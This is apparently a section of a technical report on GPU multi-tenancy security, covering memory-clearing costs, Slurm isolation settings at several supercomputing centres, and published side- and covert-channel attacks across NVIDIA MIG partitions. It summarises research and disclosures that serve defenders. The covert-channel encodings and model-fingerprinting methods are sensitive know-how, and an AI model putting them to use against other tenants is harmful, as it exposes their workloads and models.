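The minimum time to overwrite a GPU's global memory is its capacity divided by its bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can write to memory. The H100 for large servers has 80 GB of memory and a bandwidth of about 3,350 GB per second:

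80 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second ≈ 0.024 seconds

Real programs don't reach the full bandwidth. At 80% of it, clearing the memory would take about 30 milliseconds, and reading it back to check for zeros would roughly double that. Each GPU has its own memory, so a node with eight GPUs can clear them all at once in the same 30 milliseconds, or about a quarter of a second if the script handles them one by one.

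These figures hold only if the GPU itself generates the zeros. If the CPU sent 80 GB of zeros over a connection that carries 64 GB per second, a typical peak for a current server, the transfer would take at least 1.25 seconds per GPU.

SchedMD advises administrators to keep epilog scripts as short as possible, because long scripts delay the start and end of jobs. Overwriting the memory takes 30 milliseconds, which adds only 0.05% to a one-minute job. Starting the program that does the overwriting usually takes longer than the overwriting itself, and resetting the GPU takes longer still.

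The overhead becomes noticeable if clearing happens much more often than once per job. Overwriting 1 GB takes at least 0.3 milliseconds, so a program that released and requested 1 GB a thousand times per second would use 30% of the memory's bandwidth for clearing. This is one reason it makes sense for libraries such as PyTorch to keep freed blocks and for the driver to clear memory only when a process returns it to the driver.

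### The formal duty to clear

US federal agencies must protect their systems using Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Control SC-4 requires a system to prevent unauthorised and unintended transfers of information through shared resources. NIST explains that the control covers data that an earlier user produced and a later user could obtain after the system has taken the resource back. A GPU that passes from one job to the next fits this description.

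The duty is much older than GPU computing. The US Defense Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) called it "object reuse" and required systems to remove a previous user's information from storage before reassigning that storage. SC-4 covers only this problem. NIST's explanation excludes covert channels, and the control would not by itself require an operator to defend against Rowhammer.

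SC-4 specifies the required result but lets the operator choose the method. Reserving whole nodes, as the Laboratory does, would not satisfy the control on its own, because the next user receives the same GPUs. A driver that clears global memory comes closer to meeting the control, but an operator relying on it would have to show that clearing is enabled and explain what happens to local memory and registers.

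NIST's guidance for supercomputers, Special Publication 800-223, recommends sanitising compute nodes between jobs. Prout and Reuther are among its authors, according to the reference list of Prout and colleagues. The Laboratory's epilog follows this approach by clearing GPUs when a job ends. If the clearing fails, an operator can use Slurm's drain state to keep the node out of use.

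## Node sharing and exclusive allocation at three supercomputing centres

MIT Lincoln Laboratory reserves each compute node for one user at a time, but other centres weigh isolation against cost differently. On 5 May 2025, staff from three supercomputing centres compared their rules at a meeting of the Cray User Group, an association of organisations that use Cray supercomputers. *Sharing is Caring* (Di Pietrantonio, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) described one centre that allocated whole nodes, one that shared every node and one that let users choose.

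### The three policies

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) allocated whole nodes. Each node had four GH200 modules, and each module combined a 72-core NVIDIA CPU with an H100 GPU that had 96 GB of memory. CSCS was also testing one job per module, which would let up to four jobs share a node.

CSCS still allocates whole nodes for computing. Jobs on Clariden, its machine-learning cluster of about 1,200 nodes, have exclusive use of their nodes, according to CSCS's *Clariden*. CSCS's *Daint* gives the same rule for the centre's main scientific cluster, and CSCS also applies it on Bristen, a smaller cluster of 32 nodes. On Clariden and Daint, the only job nodes that users can share are those for transferring data.

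The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in the United States offers both exclusive and shared nodes on its Perlmutter machine, whose GPU nodes have four NVIDIA A100s each. Jobs in the "regular" class have their nodes to themselves. In the "shared" class, according to the May 2025 slides, a job could take one, two or three of a node's GPUs and a proportional part of its CPU cores and memory. The limit is now two GPUs, according to NERSC's *QOSes and Charges*, so a job that needs three must reserve a whole node. A shared job with one GPU gets 16 cores and 64 GB of CPU memory.

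The Pawsey centre in Australia shares every node of its Setonix supercomputer. Pawsey's *Setonix GPU Partition Quick Start* lists 192 GPU nodes, each with four AMD MI250X cards. Each card has two chips with 64 GB of memory each, and the system treats each chip as a separate GPU. Pawsey allocates the chips individually, so two users can work on one card at the same time without sharing a chip's memory or compute units.

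According to Pawsey's *Example Slurm Batch Scripts for Setonix on GPU Compute Nodes*, users on Setonix request "allocation packs". Each pack consists of half an MI250X, the eight CPU cores most directly connected to it, and 29.44 GB of CPU memory. A node has eight packs. Users can also reserve the whole node, but they are then charged for all eight packs even if they use only one.

Some centres keep separate nodes for exclusive and shared use. According to NHR@ZIB's *Slurm partition GPU A100*, the Lise supercomputer in Berlin allocates 34 A100 nodes whole and has five more on which users share the node but not its GPUs. On another node, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the four GPUs into 28 slices of 10 GB each. A user's exposure to leakage on Lise therefore depends on the queue they choose.

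### Idle GPUs and small jobs

The main argument for sharing is cost. The slides put the "real" cost of a GH200 node at about $3 to $4 per hour. A ten-hour job that uses one of the node's four GPUs therefore costs the centre $30 to $40 and leaves three quarters of the GPU capacity idle.

Users are also charged less for part of a node than for a whole one. NERSC charges 2.5 node-hours for ten hours on one shared GPU, compared with 10 for a whole node. On Pawsey's Setonix, the hourly charge is 64 service units for one allocation pack and 512 for a whole node. Pawsey has relatively few nodes and considers "suboptimal usage" unacceptable. It could ask users to combine small jobs into larger ones that fill a node, but finds this cumbersome when the jobs differ.

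Small jobs have also become more common. CSCS wants to support interactive notebooks, automated software tests, development sessions and older scientific programs that can't use four GPUs efficiently. For now, Clariden has a debug queue for short tests, where each user can run one job at a time, of up to 1.5 node-hours. The queue shortens the wait, but a test that needs one GPU still gets all four.

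The main arguments for exclusive allocation are isolation and predictable speed. Jobs on a shared node compete for memory bandwidth and the network, and heavy work on some CPU cores can heat the chip and slow the others. Tim Wickberg, chief technology officer of Slurm's developer, SchedMD, described competition for the file system as one of the biggest problems. Exclusive nodes don't fully solve this problem, because jobs on different nodes normally use the same central file system. Pawsey warns that shared jobs may not get the best pairing of CPU cores and GPU, and recommends exclusive nodes for programs that run noticeably slower as a result.

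CSCS measured a more unusual conflict inside the GH200 module, where the CPU and GPU share a fixed power budget and the CPU has priority. In a three-minute test, the GPU performed about 42.3 trillion calculations per second while the CPU was idle. When 64 CPU cores ran a similar calculation at the same time, the GPU's speed fell by 53% to 20.1 trillion. The CPU ran as fast as it did alone.

This result counts against giving the CPU and GPU of one module to different users. It is a weaker objection to running one job per module, since CSCS's *Slurm* describes the power cap, about 660 W, as applying to each module separately. The effect could also serve as a side channel, because a GPU program could time its own calculations to detect when another user's program was keeping the module's CPU busy. CSCS measured only the loss of speed and didn't test how much another user could infer from it.

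### Restricting a job to its own GPUs

On a shared node, Slurm has to stop a job from opening GPUs allocated to another job. By default, it only sets the environment variable CUDA_VISIBLE_DEVICES, which lists the GPUs that CUDA programs should use. This prevents a job from using another job's GPUs by accident but not deliberately, because a program can change its own environment variables.

Slurm enforces GPU allocations with control groups (cgroups), a Linux feature that limits what a set of processes can use. An administrator lists each GPU's device file in Slurm's configuration and turns on the ConstrainDevices setting. Slurm then places each job in a cgroup whose processes can open only the device files for the GPUs allocated to that job. According to SchedMD's *Control Group in Slurm*, the plugin that does this is the only one that can ensure a job stays within its allocation.

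ConstrainDevices is off by default, according to SchedMD's *cgroup.conf*. In SchedMD's *GPU Cgroup restrictions not working* (2017), a support engineer tested a job that had requested two GPUs. Only two GPUs were visible to the job with the setting on, but every GPU on the node was visible with it off, although the job seemed to use only the ones Slurm had assigned. The same mistake came up in SchedMD's *Issue with Enforcing GPU Usage Limits in Slurm* (2025), a mailing list thread about a short Python script that got around the GPU limits. The advice was to turn on ConstrainDevices.

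When ConstrainDevices is off, each GPU on a node can appear to have only one user when it doesn't. Unless the device files' permissions prevent it, another user on the node can open the victim's GPU and run kernels in alternation with the victim's, as the LeftoverLocals attack requires. The Laboratory prevents this by changing the permissions, while CSCS turned on ConstrainDevices for its test of one job per module.

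That test exposed a gap in how Slurm confined ordinary memory. Slurm correctly limited a job that had requested one module to that module's 72 cores, but a Linux tool listed eight memory regions where the job could place data. Four of these probably belonged to the node's CPUs and four to its GPUs, because Linux can manage a GH200's GPU memory as ordinary memory. A job might therefore place its own data in memory attached to another job's GPU. This doesn't mean it could read the other job's data, since Linux clears new pages and keeps each process's memory separate. CSCS wondered whether limiting how much memory each job used would be enough to keep its data local.

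Users can also bypass the restrictions by logging in to a node. A user with a running job can often open a remote session on the job's node, and by default that session isn't part of the job's cgroup. SchedMD recommends a login module called pam_slurm_adopt, which adds the session to the job and applies the job's limits to it.

Pawsey also uses a script that rejects, before submission, any GPU job that asks for cores or memory separately. Wickberg cautioned that a skilled user can bypass this kind of script because it runs under the user's own account. Checks that run on Slurm's central server can't be bypassed in this way. A user who bypassed the script might get an uneven share of the node, but the cgroup would still keep the job away from other users' GPUs.

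### Choosing neighbours and hiding files

Slurm can also control which jobs share a node. With the option --exclusive, a job reserves its whole node. With --exclusive=user, only jobs from the same user can share the node, which resembles the Laboratory's rule. A further plugin can extend this to jobs from one group or project, such as a research team. Sharing within a user or team keeps more GPUs busy than reserving a node for each job, as long as the user or team has enough small jobs to fill the node.

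Programs on a shared node may also leave files in /tmp, a directory for temporary data, or in /dev/shm, which stores files in the CPU's memory. By default, all programs on the node share these directories. Slurm's job_container/tmpfs plugin gives each job private versions and removes them when the job ends. SchedMD strongly recommends the plugin, partly because administrators then don't need to write complicated epilog scripts to delete the files. Pawsey uses it to give jobs private space on the node's local disk as well.

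Users on a shared node may see one another's running programs, including the names of scripts and data files, which can be sensitive even when the files themselves are private. HPC Wiki's *Cluster Data Privacy (Admin Guide)* recommends a Linux option that hides other users' processes and a Slurm option that hides their jobs. Administrators have to test these options carefully because they can interfere with monitoring software.

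These settings control which devices, files and process names a job can access, but none of them clears GPU memory. A GPU therefore still holds its old contents when Slurm assigns it to the next job.

### Shards and the Multi-Process Service

Some jobs do not need a whole GPU, so Slurm can also put several of them on the same device. The simplest method is sharding. An administrator declares that a GPU has, for example, four shards, and Slurm assigns jobs to it until they have claimed all four. The shards exist only in the scheduler's records, and according to SchedMD's *Generic Resource (GRES) Scheduling*, sharding "does not fence the processes running on the GPU".

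In SchedMD's *Options for aplitting a GPU* (2023), support staff gave the example of four users who have one shard each and agree to use 15%, 35%, 40% and 5% of a GPU. Slurm wouldn't enforce these amounts or give a fifth user the remaining 5%. A job that claimed all four shards would have the GPU to itself, but only because no shards were left. If one user took more than a fair share, the others' programs would slow down or run out of memory.

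Slurm now has an optional setting, ConstrainDeviceMemory, that limits how much GPU memory each shard can use. On an 80 GB GPU with four shards, a job with one shard could allocate at most 20 GB. The setting requires Linux kernel 6.14 or later and a GPU driver that supports the feature. It stops one job from taking all the memory, but it doesn't clear memory, assign compute units to particular jobs or prevent jobs from competing for the same cache.

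Sharding a GPU between unrelated users recreates the conditions for LeftoverLocals, because both users are allowed to run kernels on it. Sharding works on any make of GPU, including AMD models that leak local memory. An administrator who allowed it on those models would need AMD's isolation mode to prevent leaks, but that mode makes processes take turns, which removes much of the benefit of sharing.

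NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several processes run on one GPU at the same time, so a process with little work doesn't leave most of the compute units idle. Slurm can assign each job a percentage of the GPU's computing capacity. In one of SchedMD's examples, the administrator divides a GPU into 1,300 shares, and a job that requests 200 of them gets 15% of the capacity.

Slurm can assign parts of an MPS GPU to different users' jobs, but those jobs won't run simultaneously. SchedMD explains that only one user on a system can have an active MPS server, the process that manages access to the GPU. The service queues other users' requests and gives them the GPU in turn. MPS is therefore mainly useful for combining one user's processes, and a centre that needs to run different users' jobs simultaneously on the same GPU has to use something else.

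CSCS and NERSC both document MPS for use inside a single job. A CSCS example runs 32 processes on a four-GPU node, eight per GPU. In NERSC's *Running Jobs on Perlmutter*, users start MPS themselves and stop it when their program finishes. Data that one process leaves for another then stays within the job, so MPS adds no new tenant to the GPU.

MIG divides a GPU's hardware into partitions, and Slurm can assign each one as if it were a separate GPU. The administrator has to create the partitions beforehand because Slurm can't change them for each job. CSCS planned to try MIG on its GH200 nodes, but in May 2025 turning MIG on crashed the nodes, and the centre had asked NVIDIA for help.

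### The next job on an exclusive node

Exclusive allocation prevents leaks that depend on two tenants sharing a node. Jobs still share the network and central file system, so a job may reveal information through its effect on them.

When the job ends, however, the scheduler gives the same GPUs to another user. Whether that user can read the data left in their memory depends on what the driver or the epilog clears, as it does on a shared node.

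Whole-node allocation can increase how often GPUs pass between users. Suppose four users each need one GPU for an hour on a four-GPU node. If they share the node, they can run side by side, and each receives one GPU from an earlier user. If each job gets the whole node, they run one after another and each receives all four GPUs, which makes 16 transfers instead of four. Each user could then look for leftover data on three GPUs that their own work didn't need. Most of the GPUs would have been idle during the previous job, so the extra transfers don't always expose new data, but a user whose job follows a large training run could receive four recently used GPUs.

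Such a sequence can easily occur on Clariden because its debug queue draws mostly on the same nodes as its production queues. A debug job, which can use up to four nodes (16 GPUs), may therefore start on hardware that another user's training job has just released. CSCS can also stop jobs in one of Clariden's queues to make room for very large jobs. A stopped job gets a warning signal, and its owner could write code to wipe GPU memory in response, but the example from CSCS only stops the program in an orderly way.

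The centres' public guides describe cleaning up files but do not mention clearing GPU memory. CSCS cleans /dev/shm after every job on Daint, and Pawsey cleans the part of the local disk that a job used. Because the guides cover cleanup to help users avoid losing results, the omission of GPU memory is weak evidence about whether the centres clear it.

On the NVIDIA GPUs at CSCS and NERSC, the driver should clear global memory by default, but nobody seems to have published a test of their registers. AMD's fix for local memory and registers is optional, so Setonix may not have it. AMD lists ROCm 6.3.1 as the remedy for the MI250, which is closely related to Setonix's GPUs, while Pawsey's quick start guide mentions versions only up to 5.7.3. However, the guide may be out of date, and the GPU driver can be newer than the software that users load, so Setonix may still have the fix. If AMD is right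 that global memory doesn't leak on these GPUs, the next job could find at most what the last kernels left in local memory and registers.

| Allocation mode | Residual data | Side and covert channels | Attacks on live memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole node for one job | Possible when the next job starts | Mainly through the network and file system | No other tenant's job on the node |
| Whole node for one user's jobs | Possible when the node passes to another user | Mainly through the network and file system | No other tenant's job on the node |
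| Shared node, one job per GPU | Possible when a GPU passes to the next job | Also through the node's CPU, memory and internal connections | Requires a way around the limits on devices or memory |
| MIG partitions | Possible when a partition passes to the next job | Possible through parts of the chip that the partitions share | Requires a failure of the partitioning |
| MPS with users in turn | Possible at each change of user | Other users' programs don't compute on the GPU simultaneously | Possible if a waiting user's data stays in global memory |
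| Shards for different users | Possible after each kernel | Possible through the GPU's caches and compute units | Requires a failure of address translation or the driver |

The table's entries apply when nothing clears the GPU between users and the cgroup settings are on. Reliable clearing would remove the residual data risk in modes where tenants use a GPU one after another. With shards, clearing would have to happen every time the GPU switched between tenants' kernels.

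Exclusive allocation makes clearing residual data easier, because an epilog can reset every GPU on the node, or reboot the node, without interrupting anyone else. A centre that allocates half-cards, such as Pawsey, would have to check that resetting one half of an MI250X doesn't disturb a job on the other half.

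## NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU and what leaks across its partitions

When several users share a node, each job usually has its own GPU. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) instead lets different tenants use one GPU at the same time by dividing it into partitions, which NVIDIA calls instances. NVIDIA introduced MIG with the A100 in 2020 for programs too small to keep a whole data-centre GPU busy. An A100 or H100 can have up to seven partitions, and the smaller A30 up to four.

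### What each partition receives

Each partition has its own compute units and its own route to global memory. This route passes through a port on the crossbar (the switch between the compute units and the cache), part of the GPU's L2 cache, and a memory controller, which operates one portion of the memory. According to NVIDIA's MIG user guide, each of these parts belongs to only one partition. A program can therefore fill its share of the cache or use up its memory bandwidth without slowing programs in other partitions.

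An administrator chooses the partitions from a list of sizes. NVIDIA names each size after its number of compute slices and amount of memory. On an A30, a "2g.12gb" partition has two slices and 12 GB, and two such partitions fill the card. An A100 with 80 GB can hold seven "1g.10gb" partitions.

NVIDIA advertises the partitions as "fully isolated" and promises cloud providers in its user guide that one customer can't affect another's work or scheduling. NVIDIA extended these claims in 2022 with the H100, whose second version of MIG also supports confidential computing. Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) explain in *Behind Bars* that a tenant should be able to run a protected environment inside a single partition, and that NVIDIA lists cache side channels among the attacks it has mitigated there. They could not test MIG with confidential computing because NVIDIA had not yet released the driver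 for it.

MIG lets tenants compute in parallel on separate parts of the chip. By default, processes on an NVIDIA GPU instead take turns using all the compute units, which is called time slicing. NVIDIA's vGPU software normally time-slices the compute units between virtual machines too, but gives each machine a fixed part of the memory.

Under time slicing, a tenant takes over compute units and caches moments after another tenant used them. Jin, Guo and Zhang, in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, exploited this on an A10, a GPU that cloud providers commonly share through vGPU. Their program filled the cache that stores address translations, waited for the victim's turn to pass, and checked which entries the victim had displaced. This revealed which website a virtual desktop user was visiting, with up to 91% accuracy. NVIDIA decided the behaviour was not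 a bug, but told the researchers that newer GPUs would isolate these caches better.

MIG prevents tenants from taking turns on the same compute units, but tenants running in parallel can still leak information by slowing each other down when they compete for parts of the system that MIG doesn't divide. Since 2023, researchers have found several such parts.

### When a partition changes hands

MIG controls which tenant can use which part of the chip, but leftover data is a separate problem. A partition's memory can pass to somebody else either when the scheduler gives the same partition to another job or when an administrator destroys the partition and uses its memory in a new one.

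As of May 2025, Slurm could assign only fixed partitions, so a new job on a Slurm cluster usually runs in a partition that an earlier job used. It receives the same compute units and the same section of global memory as the earlier job. The driver should clear that memory between jobs, as it does on an undivided GPU.

If an administrator rearranges the partitions, one new partition could receive memory that several tenants had used. The administrator would normally have to stop the programs in the old partitions first, so the driver should already have cleared their global memory. This is an inference from how NVIDIA's driver generally handles freed memory. The four studies of MIG discussed below did not test either kind of handover.

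The driver doesn't clear local memory or registers, but if the partitions are fixed, only later jobs in the same partition should be able to read what a job leaves there, because no other jobs run on those compute units. MIG also prevents an epilog from resetting the GPU while tenants are working in other partitions, because a reset restarts the whole GPU. The epilog could still run a program inside the partition that overwrites the partition's global memory.

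### The last-level translation cache

*TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to show that data could cross between MIG partitions. It examined the translation lookaside buffers (TLBs), which cache recent address translations so that the GPU doesn't have to look up a location in the page tables, with several memory reads, every time a program uses an address.

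The A30 and A100 have three levels of TLB. Each pair of compute units has its own small TLBs, each larger cluster of compute units has a bigger one, and the whole chip shares a last-level TLB. MIG assigns entire clusters to partitions, which automatically separates the first two levels, but MIG would have to divide the last level deliberately.

The researchers tested whether MIG divides the last-level TLB between partitions by changing a page table entry in memory without updating the TLBs. The GPU would keep using the old location until other memory accesses pushed the old translation out, so the location it used showed whether that translation was still in a TLB. They repeated this with different addresses to work out the size and layout of every TLB level. Inside a MIG partition, the last-level TLB was as large as before, so each partition had access to all of it.

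Researchers built a covert channel using the last-level TLB, which has two halves, each with a small buffer for recently discarded translations. The receiver repeatedly reads pages whose translations should be in these buffers and times each read. A read takes 600 to 850 clock cycles if the translation is there and more than 1,250 if another access has displaced it. The sender displaces translations in one half's buffer to send a 0 and in the other's to send a 1.

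On an A30 with two partitions, the channel carried 31.47 kilobits per second, with an average error rate of 0.21%. With short pauses between the bits, it carried 18.04 kilobits per second without errors.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the channel on Puzl, a commercial cloud that rented out MIG partitions. They opened several accounts and managed to place three of them on one A100. The channel worked almost as well there, at 31.36 kilobits per second with 0.23% errors. It hardly slowed down when the third account trained an image-recognition model in its own partition. When the training ran in the sender's partition instead, the rate fell to 25.42 kilobits per second because the two programs had to take turns.

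Other tenants disturb the channel so little because normal programs rarely need the last-level TLB. A single cluster's TLB can cover 64 GB of memory, and no partition on these GPUs had more than 40 GB. This light use also limits what an attacker can learn about an uncooperative victim, since most of the visible activity comes when a program starts and loads its data.

The researchers recorded the first 30 seconds of training runs in a neighbouring partition. A classifier could tell from these recordings which of six machine-learning frameworks, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, the victim was using. It was right every time, even when the victim's model or data differed from those in the classifier's training examples. The researchers called the study preliminary, and it revealed nothing about the model's weights.

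They also built a defence that runs in a spare partition. It monitors the last-level TLB for unusual activity, then floods the buffers to mask the signal. The prototype disrupted the covert channel without slowing other tenants, but the operator has to give up a partition it could otherwise rent out.

NVIDIA learned of the flaw in October 2022 and opened a ticket for its developers. The researchers had heard nothing more by the time they published. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA has since said it mitigated the TLB side channel on Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100.

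### The connection to the CPU

Partitions also share the PCIe bus, which carries data between the GPU and the CPU's memory. NVIDIA's user guide doesn't list the bus among the parts that MIG assigns to individual partitions. *Veiled Pathways*, which Miao, Zhang and colleagues disclosed to NVIDIA in February 2024, measured the effect of this sharing on an 80 GB A100 with seven partitions. They copied data from the CPU to one partition while also copying data to a growing number of the others. The time for each copy increased roughly in proportion to the number of active partitions.

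In one covert channel, the sender copies a block of data to its partition to send a 1 and does nothing to send a 0. The receiver repeatedly copies small blocks to its own partition and times each copy. At 93 bits per second, 2.2% of the bits were wrong. With smaller blocks, the transmission rate rose to 6.8 kilobits per second and the error rate to 3.3%.

The bus can also reveal which language model a neighbour is running if the model is too large for its partition. Such a model can keep some weights in the CPU's memory and load them onto the GPU as each layer needs them, which is called weight offloading. Models differ in size and in how they reuse their weights, so each produces its own traffic pattern. The attacker sampled this traffic every 20 milliseconds with a monitoring function that NVIDIA provides to ordinary users. A classifier trained on labelled recordings identified which of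 12 models was running in 93.75% of cases.

An operator could block the monitoring function, but an attacker could still time its own copies. If the whole model fits in the partition's memory, it produces little traffic to observe after loading.

*Veiled Pathways* also describes a covert channel based on frequency scaling, in which one program changes the speed of the GPU's memory and another observes the change. Miao and colleagues tested it with NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service on a GeForce RTX 3080, where it carried half a bit per second. That consumer card doesn't support MIG, so the result is not evidence of a leak across MIG. They used the same service for their attacks on the GPU's video and image engines.

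### Memory barriers on the H100

MIG had left the TLB and the PCIe bus shared. Gu and colleagues, who include Tyler Sorensen of the LeftoverLocals study, instead attacked the L2 cache, which MIG does divide. They confirmed on an H100 that a program in one partition can't push another partition's data out of the cache. This rules out the usual cache attacks, which depend on such evictions.

They then looked for other effects with NVIDIA's performance profiler, which counts events inside the GPU. In one partition, they profiled a kernel that only incremented a counter and should have made almost no requests to the L2 cache. But when a program in another partition launched kernels, the profiler recorded tens of thousands of requests, nearly all of them memory barriers.

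A memory barrier is an instruction that makes a thread wait until its earlier reads and writes have taken effect. Programs use barriers to keep threads from acting on outdated data. Some barriers apply to the whole GPU, and on the H100 these affect the L2 cache in every partition. Few machine-learning programs issue GPU-wide barriers directly, but the driver triggers them each time a program launches a kernel.

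An attacker normally can't use the profiler, because it requires special privileges. Gu and colleagues therefore looked for an instruction that the barriers slow down. Ordinary reads were slower on average, but individual timings varied too much. A little-documented type of read, intended for data that threads share, slowed by only about 0.7% on average, but its timings with and without kernel launches in the other partition were clearly separate.

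In the covert channel, the sender launches kernels to send a 1 and stays idle to send a 0. The researchers report its capacity, which allows for errors:

*C* = *R* × (1 − *H*(*e*))

Here, *R* is the raw number of bits per second, *e* is the share of bits that arrive wrong, and *H*(*e*) measures how much information those errors destroy. *H* is 0 when no bits are wrong, so the capacity equals the raw rate, and it rises to 1 when half are wrong, which makes the capacity zero because the received bits are no better than random guesses. This channel's capacity peaked at 1.57 kilobits per second. It fell to 0.77 kilobits per second when two other programs on the GPU were each launching 3,000 kernels per second, because the receiver can't distinguish the sender's barriers from those of other programs.

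The side channel is more revealing, because a language model launches many kernels with different running times. A single run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small public model, launched about 19,000 kernels. The researchers recorded 20 public language models 300 times each, for three seconds at a time, with varying prompts. A classifier trained on these recordings identified the models with an average F1 score of 94.28%. The F1 score accounts for both missed and false identifications.

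The attacker can also infer the length of an answer from the recordings. The model processes the whole prompt in a phase called prefill, then produces the answer one token at a time in a phase called decode. Prefill uses longer kernels, so the barriers are farther apart. During decode, the launches come in quick succession and produce a stronger signal, and the attacker measures how long it lasts. For GPT-Neo answers of 30 to 100 tokens, this gave the exact number of tokens in 97.4% of cases. The duration of prefill indicates the length of the prompt, but with some models, such as Llama-3.2 1B, prefill is too short to measure well.

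Together, the two lengths give a rough idea of the task, but the attacker doesn't learn any of the words. A long prompt with a short answer, for example, suggests a summary. The method only works when the model answers one prompt at a time. A busy service processes prompts in batches, so the attacker could see when answers ended but not match them to prompts. Gu and colleagues argue that people who rent a partition are more likely to have light workloads without batching, which seems reasonable.

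The attack also worked on an H200. On the older A100 and A30, barriers still crossed the partitions, but launching a kernel did not trigger them, so the covert channel worked and the attacks on language models did not. GPUs with the second version of MIG were thus more exposed to the language model attacks than their predecessors. Driver versions from August 2024 to July 2025 made no difference.

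A victim could hide its activity by renting a second partition and issuing random barriers there, or by combining its work into fewer, longer kernels. Renting another partition costs money, and rewriting the kernels is difficult because much of the code is in NVIDIA's closed libraries. The researchers told NVIDIA about the leak in June 2025, and NVIDIA asked them to keep it confidential until October. They also informed AMD, whose MI300X can be partitioned in a similar way, but they had no AMD GPU to test.

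### Page-migration counters on the GH200

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) examines the GH200, the combined CPU and GPU module that CSCS uses. Programs on its GPU can read the CPU's memory directly, but more slowly than the GPU's own memory. The GPU therefore counts how often its programs access each 2 MB region of CPU memory. When a count reaches 256, the GPU notifies the driver, which moves the most recently accessed 64 KB page into GPU memory.

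The GPU has only 256 of these counters, arranged in eight sets of 32. If a set is full and a program accesses a new region, the GPU reassigns one of the counters, usually the least recently used, and discards its old count.

To test whether partitions share the counters, the researchers had a program in one partition access a page 254 times, two short of the threshold. A program in another partition then accessed several hundred pages of its own, and the first program made its last two accesses. If the second program had accessed about 360 to 380 pages, the first program's page generally stayed in CPU memory, because its counter had been reassigned to the second program. The results were the same with and without MIG.

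The covert channel works similarly. The receiver accesses a page almost 256 times, pauses, and then makes the remaining accesses. To send a 1, the sender takes over the receiver's counter during the pause, so the page doesn't move. To send a 0, the sender does nothing and the page moves. The channel carried about 8,500 bits per second with an error rate of 1.5%. Using two sets of counters at once raised the speed to 15,500 bits per second and the error rate to about 5%.

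The researchers modified NVIDIA's driver to work out how the counters were arranged, but an attacker doesn't need to. Which counter a page uses depends on the page's physical address, which an ordinary program can't see. However, programs on the GH200 can request memory in 512 MB blocks, each of which contains regions for all 256 counters. The sender can therefore cover all eight sets without knowing which one the receiver is using.

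#### Delays in the driver

All the partitions on a GH200 also share one driver. Tenants work in separate containers, but NVIDIA's vGPU software, which would give each tenant its own driver, doesn't support the GH200's Arm-based CPU. If the driver is busy with one tenant's request, it takes longer to move another tenant's page. An attacker can detect this delay by counting how many times it can access a page before the driver moves it. On an otherwise idle system, the count is usually 20 to 30.

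As a covert channel, this delay carried about 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors, but only about half the attempts succeeded. It was more useful as a side channel. Nazaraliyev and colleagues recorded 20 language models 100 times each and identified them with up to 94% accuracy. The same method distinguished 25 sample GPU programs with similar accuracy.

They also tested whether the recordings transfer to another machine, which matters because an attacker may not be able to train a classifier on the victim's server. Accuracy fell to 72% when the training data came from CloudLab, a research cloud, and the test data from Lambda, a commercial provider. Guessing among 20 models would give 5%, so the models themselves evidently account for much of the pattern.

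Once the attacker knows the model, it can estimate the combined length of the prompt and the answer. In a test of 20 prompts on Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, the estimate was off by 4.6 tokens on average. The attacker infers the length from when the program shuts down, so the method seems to suit a program that starts, answers one prompt and exits. A chatbot service keeps its model loaded, so it would not produce this signal after every answer. The test on Lambda similarly relied on the burst of activity when a model loads.

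An attacker could even use the driver's delays to identify programs that used only the CPU, telling 25 standard CPU benchmarks apart with up to 89% accuracy. The researchers attribute this to a lock that the driver needs before it can read a process's memory map. But they describe conflicts over this lock between threads of the same process, which doesn't fully explain how one tenant's program would delay another's.

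The counters themselves reveal less about ordinary programs because they only track the GPU's use of CPU memory. The researchers identified ten GPU programs from their effects on the counters with close to 95% accuracy, but they first had to change how those programs allocated memory.

#### Counts that outlast a program

One experiment with the counters found something close to residual data. A program accessed a page 128 times and exited. When it restarted and accessed the same physical page another 128 times, the page moved, which showed that the GPU had kept the old count. This happened only if another process had been using the GPU in the meantime. If the GPU had been idle, the driver reset all the counters when the program restarted.

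On a GPU with several tenants, some process is likely to be active most of the time, so the counts could survive for long periods. Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose an attack that uses these leftover counts. The attacker would need a page in the same 2 MB region of physical memory as one of the victim's pages. It would raise the counter to just below the threshold, let the victim run, and see how many more accesses it needed before its own page moved. From this it could calculate the victim's number of accesses, which the researchers expect to be accurate to within 5%. The attack would reveal only that number, not the contents of the memory.

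### NVIDIA's reply

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings in *PAGE404* but does not consider them a security issue. Its reasons are that the leak is coarse and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, the fast connection between the GH200's CPU and GPU.

The researchers answered that their attack doesn't require the attacker and the victim to share a physical NVLink connection. The tenants compete in the driver, and the researchers say this could happen even on a machine with several GH200 modules where each tenant has a separate connection. They do not report an experiment with several modules.

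NVIDIA is right that the leak is coarse, at least in the experiments so far. An attacker learns the name of a model or the approximate length of a conversation. This can still matter to a company that wants to keep its choice of model secret, or to users of a service that chooses a model by topic, because the model's name could reveal what their prompts are about.

NVIDIA's argument about NVLink is harder to assess. It may mean that tenants who don't trust each other should never share a GH200. The attack would then have no victim, but MIG on that module would be unsuitable for public clouds, where NVIDIA recommends using it. If NVIDIA means only that tenants don't compete for NVLink bandwidth, the argument doesn't address the counters or the driver. Clusters such as CSCS's give each job whole GH200 nodes, so a job has no other tenant to spy on.

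Only NVIDIA can fix the underlying problem, by giving each partition its own counters and separating the tenants' work in the driver. The researchers warn that even giving each tenant a separate driver might only move the delays to the software that coordinates the drivers.

### What crossed the partitions

| Study | Shared part | GPU | Covert channel | What the attacker inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
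| Zhang and colleagues | Last-level TLB | A30 and A100 | 31.47 kilobits per second, 0.21% errors (A30) | Which of six machine-learning frameworks |
| Miao and colleagues | PCIe bus | A100 | 6.8 kilobits per second, 3.3% errors | Which of 12 language models, with weight offloading |
| Gu and colleagues | Effects of memory barriers on the L2 cache | H100 | 1.57 kilobits per second, after allowing for errors | Which of 20 language models, and the length of answers |
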